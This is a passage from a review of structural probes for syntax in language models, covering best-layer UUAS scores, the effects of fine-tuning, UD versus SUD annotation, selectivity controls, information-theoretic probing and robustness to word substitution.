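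Agarwal and colleagues subtracted each word's layer-0 embedding from its vectors at later layers before training the probes, to reduce the influence of word meaning. Their curves therefore show how much of the tree a probe can recover from what the layers have added, so they are hard to compare directly with curves from complete vectors.

Vigneaux and colleagues used complete vectors and listed the best position for each of six models. They numbered positions in half-layers for BERT-base, ModernBERT-base and GPT-2-base, so the table converts those numbers into layers. The UUAS values come from the Penn Treebank's development set.

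| Model | Type | Best position | Share of the way through | UUAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | encoder | layer 8 of 12, after attention | 63% | 81.5% |
| DeBERTa-v3-base | encoder | layer 9 of 12 | 75% | 78.8% |
| ModernBERT-base | encoder | layer 15 of 22, after attention | 66% | 76.2% |
| GPT-2-base | decoder | layer 8 of 12, after attention | 63% | 77.6% |
| GPT-J-6B | decoder | layer 8 of 28 | 29% | 78.3% |
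| RoBERTa-Shuffle-n1 | encoder | layer 9 of 12 | 75% | 9.3% |

BERT-base and GPT-2-base peak at the same point in the network, so an early peak is not a general feature of decoders. GPT-J-6B peaks much earlier, but it differs from GPT-2-base in size, number of layers, how it represents word order, and its use of attention and the feed-forward network in parallel. The comparison can't show which of these differences moves the peak.

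GPT-J-6B's best layer is also layer 8, counted from the start, but ModernBERT-base peaks at layer 15 of 22 and BERT-large at layer 15 or 16 of 24. Neither the layer number nor the relative position of the peak is constant across models. These results don't fit a rule that every model needs about eight layers to recover most of a tree, which would make the peak's relative position fall as models gained layers.

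RoBERTa-Shuffle-n1 is a version of RoBERTa that other researchers trained on sentences with their words in random order. Its score varied only between 8.4% and 9.3% across all layer positions, yet it peaked at the same position as DeBERTa-v3-base. The position of a model's best layer therefore means little without the score at that layer.

None of these decoder results is a root or depth score. Vigneaux and colleagues left out the root relation because it doesn't connect a word to any other word in the sentence, and Agarwal and colleagues left it out of the UUAS calculation. Agarwal and colleagues also trained a second probe that chooses a head for each word, with "root" as one of the options, but its score covers every word, so the root would account for only a twentieth of the score in a 20-word sentence. A decoder's best layer for tree edges is a reasonable place to start looking for the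 root, but the best layer for the root may differ, as it does in BERT-large.

### How fine-tuning changes root and depth scores

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a specific task, and it can change what a probe finds at a given layer. Pérez-Mayos, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Evolution of Syntactic Information Encoded by BERT's Contextualized Representations*, tracked root accuracy and depth correlation during fine-tuning. They fine-tuned BERT-base on six tasks and saved 30 copies of the model during each training run. They trained new depth and distance probes on layer 7 of every copy, using Hewitt and Manning's set-up. They repeated each run five times and averaged the results.

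Training on the two parsing tasks raised root accuracy and depth correlation sharply in the first steps, and both then stayed high. When the training data for dependency parsing came from a smaller English treebank, both scores dropped briefly before rising. The gain was largest for dependency parsing on the Penn Treebank, which also supplied the probe's training data, so some of that gain may come from training on the same sentences and annotation.

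Constituency parsing gave a similar improvement, although Pérez-Mayos and colleagues had the model do it by assigning one label to each word. They take this as a sign that tree structure can emerge without an explicit tree in the task, but the labels encoded the tree, so the model still learned from complete parses.

Part-of-speech tagging had the opposite effect, and both scores fell throughout training. BERT reached 95% tagging accuracy by the second of the 30 saved copies and ended at 97%, so most of the decline happened after it had largely learned the task. Most English words have a preferred part of speech, and neighbouring words usually settle the unclear cases, so the model can usually tag words without preserving the whole tree. The losses were smaller for depth than for distance. Pérez-Mayos and colleagues suggest that knowing the root, usually a verb, may help to tag the words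 around it. However, their descriptions of the root curve conflict. They say in the main text that root accuracy fell slightly less than depth correlation, but in the appendix they list it among the scores that fell most.

The other three tasks were question answering, paraphrase recognition, and semantic role labelling, which identifies who did what to whom. All three caused a slow, lasting decline, more noticeable in root accuracy than in depth correlation. This would be expected if fine-tuning blurred small differences between words near the top of the tree, because this can change the predicted root while hardly affecting the depth ranking.

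Pérez-Mayos and colleagues describe syntactic information as "preserved" in these three tasks. That description is fair for depth correlation but generous for root accuracy, which falls steadily. They also dispute the conclusion of *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* (Merchant et al., 2020) that fine-tuning is conservative and does not make BERT forget linguistic information. The disagreement is partly about degree, since a slow decline can look like stability or forgetting depending on how much change one expects.

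The probes covered only layer 7, so a drop in accuracy there could mean that fine-tuning removed the information or moved it to another layer. If fine-tuning shifted the best layer for identifying the root from 7 to 5, accuracy at layer 7 would fall even if the highest accuracy across layers stayed the same. Repeating the experiment on all 12 layers would show whether the information was lost or moved.

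### Explanations for the middle-layer peak

An explanation has to account for both the rise and the fall in results across layers, and the rise is easier to explain. Attention needs several layers to combine words into phrases and phrases into larger units. This fits the order that Someya and colleagues found in BERT. It also fits Jawahar and colleagues' results on agreement, where the hardest sentences needed slightly later layers.

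The usual explanation for the fall is that later layers shift towards the model's own task of predicting words. Cheng and colleagues tested six decoders by converting each layer's vectors into a prediction of the next token. The prediction error fell steadily and was always lowest at the last layer. They also measured intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which a layer's vectors vary, and found that it peaks at intermediate layers. They cite earlier research that links this peak to the building of abstract linguistic features. In one such study, the peak was where models began to distinguish sentences that look almost identical but differ in structure.

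BERT's loss of information about sentence length fits the same account. At layer 12, the length classifier scored 69.5% on the trained model and 90.9% on the untrained one, so training seems to have replaced some information in the later layers. But this evidence is indirect, because Cheng and colleagues wanted to explain why intermediate layers best predict brain activity, not why syntax is easiest to read there. A linear probe might also predict any property more easily from a layer whose vectors vary in more directions.

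Another possibility is that later layers keep the syntactic information in a form that a linear probe can't read. *Hitting "Probe"rty with Non-Linearity, and More* applied a non-linear distance probe to every layer of BERT-base and BERT-large. This probe was more effective than the linear one, and the results suggested that syntactic information builds up gradually over the layers. If a non-linear probe closed most of the gap in scores between the middle and final layers, the drop would mainly come from a change in how the information is encoded, whereas a real loss of information would be more likely if the gap stayed the same.

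In *Gated Tree Cross-Attention for Checkpoint-Compatible Syntax Injection in Decoder-Only LLMs*, Gao, Wang and Ding (2026) added a component to Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B that supplies information from a constituency parser at each layer. They then trained distance probes on every layer. UUAS rose mainly in the earlier and later layers and less in the middle. The vectors of the outer layers can therefore hold tree structure that a linear probe can read, so neither the probe nor the vectors' size explains their usual low scores. However, the extra structure came from the parser, so the experiment doesn't explain why the unmodified models have less of it in those layers.

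These explanations all concern the layer where a probe can read the information, but the model may compute it at a different layer. Suppose three entries of each word's vector at layer 3 are either 1 or −1, and their product is 1 for the main verb and −1 for every other word. The depth probe can't detect this pattern, because squaring weighted sums combines entries only two at a time. If layer 7 then converts the product into a single entry, 0 for the main verb and 1 for every other word, the probe's root accuracy jumps at layer 7, although the model had already identified the root at layer 3. The expected layer has the same weakness, because it is calculated from probe scores.

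If layer 3 computes several clues to the root and no later layer combines them, a probe may learn to combine them itself. The probe's accuracy would then suggest that the model had identified the root, when the model had only computed the clues.

To find where a model computes the root, researchers would have to change or remove one layer's update and measure the effect on later layers. Such experiments are still uncommon. Graichen and colleagues found that only 19% of the studies they reviewed intervened in the model at all.

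## What else can raise or lower the scores

A root or depth score depends not only on the language model but also on the grammar used to label the sentences, the wording of the test sentences and the probe. Researchers have tested several of these influences by changing one at a time.

### The choice of grammar

In "She is a doctor", UD makes "doctor" the root and hangs the other three words from it. Surface-Syntactic UD (SUD), the variant that treats function words as heads, makes "is" the root. "She" and "doctor" hang from "is", and "a" hangs from "doctor". The tree depth is therefore 1 in UD and 2 in SUD. Prepositions can also change the depth. In "He put the keys in the box", UD hangs "box" directly from "put", for a depth of 2. SUD places "in" between the two words, which raises the depth to 3.

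Kulmizev and colleagues tested which scheme fits the vectors better by training depth and distance probes separately on UD trees and on SUD trees for each of 13 languages. They then compared the share of words that got the right head.

On average, the probes scored higher with UD than with SUD from layer 3 onwards in BERT and layer 2 onwards in ELMo. In BERT the gap reached three percentage points at layer 7, and four points when the probes used a weighted average of all layers. For Italian and Japanese it exceeded ten points. Basque, Turkish and, to a lesser extent, Finnish tended to score higher with SUD, mainly in BERT's first four and last two layers. The evidence for Turkish is inconsistent, though, because the paper also reports overall Turkish scores of 52% for UD and 43% for SUD.

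Neither treebank size nor a general difficulty in parsing SUD trees explains the gap. Cutting every treebank to the size of the smallest, 3,664 sentences, left the gap almost unchanged. A full parser built by retraining BERT scored 89.9% on UD and 89.6% on SUD, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Tree depth explains more of UD's advantage. SUD trees had an average depth of 5.9, compared with 4.2 for UD. The more depth a language's trees gained under SUD, the larger UD's advantage was, with a correlation of 0.82 across the 13 languages. UD also tended to do better in languages with many prepositions and postpositions, but these words are one reason SUD trees are deeper, so the two explanations overlap. Chinese helps to separate them, because only 5% of the words in its treebank are prepositions or postpositions, yet SUD makes its trees 2.3 levels deeper on average. UD still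 had a clear advantage in Chinese, which suggests that depth is the better explanation, although this is only one language. Part of UD's better fit may therefore come from its flatter trees, and not from any similarity between UD's analysis and BERT's.

The SUD probes, however, were slightly better at finding the root and the words directly below it. One possible reason is that SUD roots are more often auxiliaries and other finite verbs, which are easy to recognise, whereas a UD root can be a noun such as "doctor". Kulmizev and colleagues didn't test this. Someone who compared the schemes by root accuracy alone could have concluded that BERT's representations fit SUD better than UD.

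The choice of annotation scheme can also affect probes that don't involve trees. *A Matter of Framing* compared several ways of labelling who did what to whom in the same English sentences, and the choice of labels changed the results of probing BERT. Papers that report root or depth scores should therefore name their annotation scheme, because scores from two papers that used different schemes may differ for reasons unrelated to the models.

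### Clause types with the same tree distance

A study from May 2026, *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, held the UD distance between two words fixed and asked whether the probe's predicted distance still changed. It used sets of three questions:

- What did she see him eat?
- What did she expect him to eat?
- What did she think he ate?

In the researchers' analysis, a single edge joins the pronoun "him" or "he" to the last verb in each question. They trained distance probes on 13 decoders with 1 to 27 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, and applied the probes to 1,000 sets of these questions. In most layers of all 13 models, the probes predicted a larger distance between pronoun and verb in "him to eat" than in "him eat", and a smaller one in "he ate". The predicted distances were around 2 or 3, and they typically changed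 by 0.1 to 0.3.

The extra word "to" could explain the larger distance but not the smaller one. The researchers propose an explanation from Noam Chomsky's Minimalist grammar, in which a speaker builds a sentence in stages called phases. The finite clause "he ate" is a phase that contains both the subject and the verb. The theory does not cover vectors, so the researchers also assume that models give words in the same completed phase vectors that are closer together.

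They also checked whether the meaning of the first verb explained the difference. With "expect" in both "expect he ate" and "expect him to eat", the distance was still larger for the infinitive in every model. They then replaced the hidden state of the first verb with one from a different type of question, leaving the words unchanged. In 10 of the 13 models, the distance between the pronoun and the last verb changed as predicted for both directions of the replacement. In Qwen3-4B, it changed opposite to the prediction for one direction.

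The claim that the UD distance stays fixed is the weak point. An automatic parser gave the pronoun and verb the same distance throughout 98.8% of the sets, but the paper mentions another analysis, in which "him" attaches to the first verb. If the treebank used to train the probes follows that analysis, "him" and "eat" are two edges apart, while "he" and "ate" are only one. The smaller distance for "he ate" would then be correct, and the extra word "to" could account for the rest of the difference. Swapping the first verb's hidden state doesn't settle this, because a different verb can also change which word the pronoun attaches to.

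Nobody ran a depth probe on these questions. If predicted depths shift by similar amounts between clause types, the predicted root could change in sentences where two verbs have nearly equal predicted depths.

### Guessing the root from word type and position

A probe might find the root by looking for a finite verb, one that shows tense, such as "slept" or "is". In a sentence with one such verb, this rule often gives the same answer as a full parse. In Hewitt and Manning's tests, probes found 54.3% of roots from context-free embeddings, using word identity alone. BERT's vectors also contain information about position, so a probe could learn to prefer an earlier or a later verb.

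The following sentences would expose such rules:

| Sentence | Root in UD | First finite verb | Last finite verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cat slept | slept | slept | slept |
| The dog chased the cat that slept | chased | chased | slept |
| The cat that the dog chased slept | slept | chased | slept |
| The cat that slept knew that the dog barked | knew | slept | barked |
| She is a doctor | doctor | is | is |
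| No idea why the dog barked | idea | barked | barked |
| What a beautiful day | day | none | none |

A probe that always chose the first finite verb would be right on only the first two sentences. One that always chose the last would be right on only the first and third. Both rules fail on the fourth sentence, and in the last three the probe must skip verbs or find the root without one. A test set with a few hundred sentences of each kind would be much more informative than one average over a treebank.

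Another useful baseline would be how often the first finite verb, according to the treebank's own part-of-speech tags, is the root. Root accuracy would be evidence that a model knows sentence structure only to the extent that it exceeded this baseline.

Published error breakdowns for roots are scarce. In the most informative one, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues found that their probe confused the root with verbs in other clauses, as one would expect from a probe that relies partly on word type. Kulmizev and colleagues' finding that SUD roots are slightly easier to identify fits the same explanation. These breakdowns don't show how accuracy changes with the number of verbs in a sentence, which the table would test.

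### Control tasks and selectivity

A large probe may also memorise which words tend to have which labels. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) tests for this with control tasks, which have the same format as real tasks but use random labels. Each distinct word gets one label and keeps it in every sentence. In the control task for part-of-speech tagging, "dog" might always count as an adverb. In the control task for finding each word's head, each distinct word is randomly assigned to attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last.

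The labels in the control task are arbitrary, so a probe can only get them right by recognising the word and remembering its label. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real grammar task minus its accuracy on the control task.

They trained probes on the first layer of ELMo with sentences from the Penn Treebank. The simplest probes were a linear one for tags and a bilinear one for heads, which scored each pair of words with a single weight matrix. The others were neural networks with one or two hidden layers of 1,000 units.

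| Task and probe | Real accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tags, linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Tags, one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Tags, two hidden layers | 97.3% | 93.2% | 4.2 |
| Heads, bilinear | 89.0% | 82.4% | 6.6 |
| Heads, one hidden layer | 92.3% | 93.0% | −0.7 |
| Heads, two hidden layers | 93.9% | 92.0% | 1.9 |

For tags, the networks were hardly more accurate than the linear probe but memorised far more. For heads, the network with one hidden layer gained over three points on the real task, yet it did even better on the invented one. Even the bilinear probe memorised a great deal. (The paper's text gives its selectivity as 16.7, but that figure belongs to a version trained with dropout, which randomly switches off some of the inputs during training.)

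Smaller networks were more selective. Cutting the hidden units from 1,000 to 10 in the network with one hidden layer raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its tagging accuracy by 0.1 points. Dropout, the most common way of constraining a probe, didn't reliably raise selectivity.

Memorisation can also distort comparisons between layers. A linear probe tagged words slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was 5.4 points higher on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe can identify individual words more easily from the first layer and uses their identities to predict their tags. The same could happen with roots, so root accuracy may depend more on word identity in earlier layers than in later ones.

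Hewitt and Liang left the root word out of the head task, so their results include no selectivity for root identification. A control task for it would be easy to build by giving each distinct word a random number and treating the word with the lowest number in a sentence as its root. If "dog" has 1, "cat" 2, "slept" 3, "chased" 4, "the" 5 and "that" 6, the control root of "The cat that the dog chased slept" is "dog". A control for word depth would give each distinct word a random depth. Limisiewicz and Mareček's randomly generated trees served a similar purpose, and their low depth correlations suggest that a linear depth probe has limited capacity to memorise.

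Controls can test for the effect of position as well as words. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to separate successful from failed hidden states in a model's reasoning. A probe could do this partly by learning which positions succeed most often. One of the study's controls therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position, which kept each position's success rate but randomized which states were labeled successful. All 50 probes trained on the unshuffled labels beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1.

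A control for tree depth could shuffle the depths among sentences of the same length. A probe trained on the shuffled depths could learn only how depth varies with length, so the difference between its score and the real probe's would show what the vectors reveal about depth beyond the effect of length. For root identification, the control could shuffle root positions among sentences of the same length.

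Selectivity has its own flaw, since it treats control accuracy as a measure of the probe alone when the model also affects it. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) repeated a part-of-speech control on a model with random weights, and accuracy dropped substantially for all three probing methods. Hewitt and Liang's control accuracy for tags also varied with the same linear probe, from 71.2% on ELMo's first layer to 65.2% on its second. Two models can therefore differ in selectivity with the same probe because one model's vectors make words easier to identify. Selectivity is still standard, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents it as the baseline for judging a probe's accuracy.

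### The case for the strongest probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the preference for weak probes. They define probing as measuring mutual information, the number of bits by which a vector reduces uncertainty about a label:

```
information = H(label) − H(label | vector)
```

H(label) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the vector, and H(label | vector) is what remains afterwards. Researchers can't measure the remaining uncertainty directly, so they estimate it from the probe's errors. If the probe is imperfect, this estimate is too high, and the estimate of the vector's information about the label is therefore too low.

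Suppose a probe must predict whether a given word in a seven-word sentence is the root. One word in seven is the root, so the uncertainty is 0.59 bits per word. If a small probe reduces this to 0.30 bits, the vectors contain at least 0.29 bits of information about the label. If a large probe reduces it to 0.20 bits, they contain at least 0.39. The higher figure is closer to the truth, regardless of the probe's size. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should always use the probe that performs best.

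Another objection, to selectivity itself, is that choosing a probe for high selectivity means choosing one that is bad at memorising, although memorising words is part of knowing a language. This is because the ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table that stores each word's label and guesses the most common label for unknown words.

But they also prove an awkward consequence of their argument. If BERT never produces exactly the same vector for two words in different contexts, its vectors determine the original sentence, so they contain exactly as much information about the parse tree as the sentence does. A perfect probe would then measure how well sentences determine trees and reveal nothing about BERT. It would do equally well on an untrained network that also kept every input distinct.

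Pimentel and colleagues accept this and suggest that the useful question is how easily a probe can extract the information, though they don't define ease. Limiting a probe's size is one rough way to measure ease of extraction, so their position is closer to that of the defenders of simple probes than their advice implies.

Their experiments compared multilingual BERT with fastText, a set of context-free word embeddings, in 11 languages. BERT provided more information about part-of-speech tags in only five of them. It provided more about the grammatical relation between a word and its head in all 11, and the largest gain, in English, was 12% of the initial uncertainty. That percentage understates the gain, because fastText left only 1.00 of the initial 4.48 bits unexplained and BERT left 0.45, which means BERT removed more than half of the uncertainty that remained. Unlike a probe that must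 find the root, this probe also received the vector of the correct head, so it did not have to do the part of the task that depends most on context.

In root identification with a depth probe, a strong probe can inflate the score in fewer ways than this dispute implies. The probe estimates each word's depth from that word's vector alone, so it can't parse the sentence by comparing words. In theory one vector may identify the whole sentence, but a probe trained on a few thousand sentences could hardly exploit that. Its most realistic shortcut is to memorise each word's usual depth, which a context-free baseline measures. A TreeDepth classifier is harder to judge because its input combines the whole sentence, so it might work out some of the structure itself. Comparing classifiers of several sizes, each with an untrained network as a baseline, would show how much of a score depends on the classifier.

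Both the size and the training loss of a probe can affect its scores. Hall Maudslay and colleagues got quite different scores by changing only the loss.

### Distance between words and nesting

A probe can also do well because most edges are short. Diego-Simón and colleagues trained distance probes and Polar Probes on layer 16 of Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large, using 11,827 sentences from the UD English Web Treebank. They tested them on ordinary sentences from the same treebank and on 80,000 generated sentences, most of them built in one of three patterns with up to three levels of nesting:

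| Pattern | Example with two levels |
|---|---|
| Prepositional phrases | The mouse by the cat beside the fox moves |
| Centre embedding | The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves |
| Right branching | The cat believes that the fox expects that the mouse moves |

For the generated sentences, they recorded how often the probe recovered the edge between a subject and its verb. To vary the distance without nesting, they put adverbs between the two words, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves". A distance of three words lowered accuracy by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1.

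Diego-Simón and colleagues varied nesting without varying distance by testing the innermost clause of the centre-embedded sentences, where the subject and verb are always adjacent, as in "the fox protects". Accuracy fell as they added levels of nesting above this clause. In this test the model's raw vectors, without any trained transformation, did as well as the probes, which they attribute to the two words being adjacent.

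Results on ordinary text were similar. Accuracy fell as the distance between the words and the depth of the head increased, and by depth 10 the probes did only about as well as the raw vectors. The predictability of the words made little difference. A classifier trained to predict the probes' successes also relied mostly on distance and depth.

In centre-embedded sentences, the inner clauses are deeper but their subjects and verbs are closer together. The probes did better on the inner clauses, so the distance between subject and verb mattered more than depth. In right-branching sentences, where that distance is constant, accuracy declined with depth but recovered somewhat towards the last clause.

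The Polar Probe parsed even simple sentences with a single prepositional phrase wrongly more often than correctly. In sentences like "The mouse by the cat moves", it often linked the verb to both "mouse" and "cat". It did worse when the nouns were both singular or both plural, since either could then be the subject. Errors were less common with BERT-large, whose attention runs in both directions.

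Diego-Simón and colleagues still consider structural probes a success. Overall, the probes recovered edges far more accurately than the raw vectors or a baseline that used only the distance between words in the sentence. The researchers suggest several reasons for the failures. Most edges in the training data join neighbouring words, so the probe may have learned to favour short links. The models may also encode syntax in a form that a linear probe distorts, or they may not represent these structures accurately. Only the last would be a failure of the language model. Training the probe on more long-distance edges, which the researchers suggest for future work, would directly test the first explanation.

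### Which relations probes recover

In August 2026, Vigneaux and colleagues refined this result by asking what distinguishes the grammatical relations that a distance probe recovers well from those it often misses. They ran a regression on 42 relations in the Penn Treebank, using as predictors the average distance between head and dependent on a logarithmic scale, the spread of these distances, and the diversity of the heads.

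Their measure of diversity is an entropy that treats similar words as partly the same:

```
diversity = − Σₓ p(x) · log₂ ( Σᵧ similarity(x, y) · p(y) )
```

Here p(x) is the share of the relation's edges that have the word x as their head. A relation with two equally common heads has a diversity of 1 bit if their similarity is 0, and 0.15 bits if it is 0.8. A relation whose heads are spread across the vocabulary has high diversity.

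For BERT-base, the three predictors explained 74% of the variation between relations. With the other predictors held fixed, each additional bit of head diversity lowered the share of recovered edges by 8 percentage points. Doubling the typical distance lowered it by about 17 points, assuming natural logarithms. A wider spread of distances raised it, which the researchers attribute to the larger number of short, easy edges in such relations. Diversity among the dependents had no comparable effect.

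DeBERTa, ModernBERT, GPT-2 and GPT-J showed the same pattern. In the version of RoBERTa trained on shuffled words, the effect of distance almost vanished and the effect of head diversity changed sign. Vigneaux and colleagues conclude that the pattern doesn't come from the treebank or the scoring method alone. But the shuffled-word model recovered fewer than 10% of all edges, so there was little success for any predictor to explain.

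They interpret the effect of diversity as a sign of limited abstraction, because a model with a fully abstract notion of "subject" should link subjects to familiar and unfamiliar kinds of verbs equally well. But the probe is a single linear map, and a relation with very different heads may be harder for such a map to fit, even if the model itself handles the relation consistently.

### From edges to roots and depths

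Both studies score edges, so their results apply only indirectly to root identification and tree depth. The root has no head, so distance to a head cannot make it hard to find. A depth probe can give the main verb the smallest depth even if a distance probe fails to link that verb to a subject five words away.

A mistake can lower one score without affecting the other. In UD, "The mouse by the cat moves" has the root "moves" and a depth of 3, because "cat" is attached to "mouse", which is attached to "moves". If a parse attaches "cat" directly to "moves", the root is still correct but the depth falls to 2. Such errors make trees too flat and cannot be detected from root accuracy.

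Nesting is likely to lower tree-depth scores more than root-identification scores, because accuracy declines at greater depths, which doesn't affect the edges next to the root. The main source of error in root identification is more likely to be another verb that resembles the root.

Running depth probes on the 80,000 generated sentences would test these predictions, since the correct root and depth follow from each pattern. Any of the adverbs would work for root identification, but a test of tree depth should use single adverbs, which change the distance between subject and verb without changing the correct depth. "The mouse moves" and "The mouse quickly moves" both have a depth of 2 in UD, but "The mouse quickly and silently moves" has a depth of 3, because "and" attaches to "silently", which attaches to "quickly".

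## Whether the answers survive when words are replaced

"The lamp that the river taught sneezed" is nonsense, but it has the same tree as "The cat that the dog chased slept". In both, the last verb is the root and the depth is 4. A probe that picks the root by sentence structure should pick the last verb in both, while one that relies on word associations, such as between dogs and chasing, should do worse on the nonsense sentence.

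A replacement with the right part of speech can still change the tree. "Chased" and "said" are both past-tense verbs, but replacing "chased" with "said" in "The cat that the dog chased slept" turns the sentence into a noun phrase about a cat that, according to the dog, slept. The root is now "cat" and the depth is 3, so a test that kept the old labels would count these correct answers as errors.

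### Root and depth after two replacements

La Malfa and colleagues ran such a test in 2022 and revised it in 2023. They define root identification and tree-depth estimation as separate tasks, each with its own probe. Both probes take a sentence cut or padded to 20 words, with the vectors of all its words joined end to end.

They used six English corpora, including the English Web Treebank and PUD, a UD treebank of only 1,000 sentences. They compared two sets of context-free word vectors, GloVe and Word2Vec, with the last, fifth-last and ninth-last layers of BERT and RoBERTa (layers 12, 8 and 4 in a 12-layer model). Each probe was a network of three fully connected layers with about 10 million weights, which did better than the convolutional and recurrent networks they also tried.

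The substitutes came from WordNet, a database that links English words by meaning. The procedure for each sentence was as follows.

1. Replace up to a fixed number of words with WordNet relatives that have the same part of speech. In the final version, a parser filters the candidates. The new sentence need not keep the old meaning.
2. Run the altered sentence through the frozen model and the probe, and measure how far the score falls.
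3. Repeat this for several altered versions and keep the one with the largest fall.

The reported loss is the average of these largest falls over N sentences, with k altered versions of each:

```
loss = (1/N) · Σₛ  max over j = 1…k of [ score(s) − score(altered version j of s) ]
```

The table gives the losses with up to two words replaced. An accuracy loss of 0.44 is a drop of 44 percentage points. The last two columns are from a comparison in which La Malfa and colleagues inserted random words.

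| Vectors | Root accuracy | Depth score | Depth Spearman | Root accuracy, random words | Depth score, random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| Word2Vec | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.01 | 0.61 | 0.31 |
| BERT, ninth-last layer | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.65 | 0.39 |
| BERT, fifth-last layer | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.39 |
| BERT, last layer | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.39 |
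| RoBERTa, ninth-last layer | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| RoBERTa, fifth-last layer | 0.52 | 0.28 | −0.01 | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| RoBERTa, last layer | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.56 | 0.36 |

In the 2022 version, La Malfa and colleagues describe performance after a single word replacement as no better than random guessing. They conclude that syntactic representations are brittle in modern language models as much as in context-free vectors, and warn against comparing these representations with the structures linguists attribute to human language.

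The choice of layer made little difference. BERT's last layer lost about ten points less root accuracy than its earlier layers, but RoBERTa's three layers lost almost the same amount, and for depth BERT's last layer lost slightly more than the others. The losses varied a lot between corpora, with standard deviations of 0.12 to 0.21 for the root and 0.21 to 0.25 for depth in these two models. A layer that starts with a lower score can lose less, so a small loss isn't necessarily a sign of robustness.

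The paper charts its results for each corpus, but its tables give losses by corpus only for a version of GloVe with vectors adjusted to fit known synonyms and antonyms. With these vectors, the depth score fell by 0.07 on one corpus and 0.78 on another. These figures should be treated with caution because the final version of the paper prints identical losses for two replacement methods, probably because of a copying error.

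The depth correlation changed little, falling by at most 0.10 even with random words. Sentence length is a likely reason. Replacing words leaves the length unchanged, and in ordinary text longer sentences tend to have deeper trees. A probe that estimates depth partly from length would still rank the sentences by depth roughly correctly, whatever words they contained.

### Do the vectors break, or the probes?

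The GloVe results are the best reason to doubt that the losses reflect the language models. On unaltered sentences, GloVe nearly matched BERT, whereas in Hewitt and Manning's tests BERT found far more roots than context-free embeddings did. Hewitt and Manning's probe used one word's vector at a time, so any information about context had to come from the model. La Malfa and colleagues gave their probes the whole sentence, so the probes themselves could combine the words. With GloVe they had to, because GloVe's vector for "slept" is the same in every sentence.

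GloVe also doesn't represent the sentence as a whole, so replacing two words in a 20-word sentence leaves the vectors of the other 18 unchanged. The 44-point loss must therefore come from how the probe handles the two new vectors. BERT lost up to 61 points, but its probes had the same design and could have the same weakness.

Such probes had few training examples. With 768 numbers per word, a 20-word sentence gives the probe 15,360 inputs. A fully connected network has separate weights for each word position, so what it learns about a main verb in third place doesn't carry over to one in seventh place. On PUD, the probe has at least 10,000 weights for every training sentence. La Malfa and colleagues stopped training when the probes began to overfit, which limits memorisation but doesn't make up for the shortage of examples.

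The 2022 version of the study also includes linear probes. These have the same three layers but no non-linear function between them, so each probe is equivalent to one linear map. With one word replaced, they lost 0.50 to 0.62 in root accuracy, compared with 0.55 to 0.65 for the non-linear probes, so non-linearity isn't the cause of the drop. But a linear map with 15,360 inputs can still fit almost any labels on 1,000 sentences. A fairer test would use a probe that applies the same weights to every word, like Hewitt and Manning's depth probe.

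Keeping the worst of several versions makes the losses larger still. Suppose each altered version independently has a 10% chance of turning a right answer into a wrong one. A single version would then spoil 10% of the right answers, but the worst of ten would spoil 65%, because 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65. The real figure would be lower, since versions of one sentence have most of their words in common. The published procedure also starts each sentence's loss at zero, so a replacement that corrects a wrong answer never offsets one that does harm. (The small negative losses in depth correlation can't come from this rule, so that score must have had a different calculation.)

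La Malfa and colleagues chose the worst case to measure how badly a probe can fail. Their figures don't show how often an ordinary replacement changes the root or the depth, and they aren't comparable with results from studies that test one random replacement per sentence.

Some of the substitutions also change the grammar. One of the paper's examples contains "surround Canada spokeswoman", which is hardly grammatical. WordNet groups words by broad part of speech and meaning, so a new verb may not take the same kind of object as the old one. La Malfa and colleagues address this objection by parsing the original and altered sentences automatically. They found that WordNet replacements left the trees almost unchanged, while random words changed them noticeably. But a parser had already helped to select the substitutes, which makes agreement more likely, and a parser produces a tree for any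 string of words, even an ungrammatical one.

Random words lowered root accuracy by only three to nine points more than the WordNet substitutes did. If the probes followed grammar, the difference should have been much larger. Either the probes fail on unexpected words in general, or the worst WordNet version had already caused most of the errors that replacing words could cause. The second explanation is quite likely, given how low the scores had fallen.

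La Malfa and colleagues also point out that the altered sentences stayed close to the originals in vector space. In the 2022 tests with one replacement, the average cosine similarity was between 0.92 and 0.98, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. The comparison covers the whole sentence, which helps explain the high values. If 20 word vectors have equal length and one is replaced by a completely unrelated vector, the similarity is still 0.95. This holds even if the changed word is the main verb, whose vector matters most for identifying the root.

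### Invented words

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, used a smaller probe and more drastic replacements. They named their test after "Jabberwocky", Lewis Carroll's poem full of invented words. They took a set of nonwords that another researcher had checked for plausibility from a database of English-looking nonwords, and added regular endings, such as those for plurals and tenses, to make 1,361 invented words. They then replaced every noun, verb, adjective and adverb in the test sentences of the English Web Treebank for which they had an invented word with the same detailed part-of-speech tag, which left the correct trees unchanged. For example, "presentations" became "briticists".

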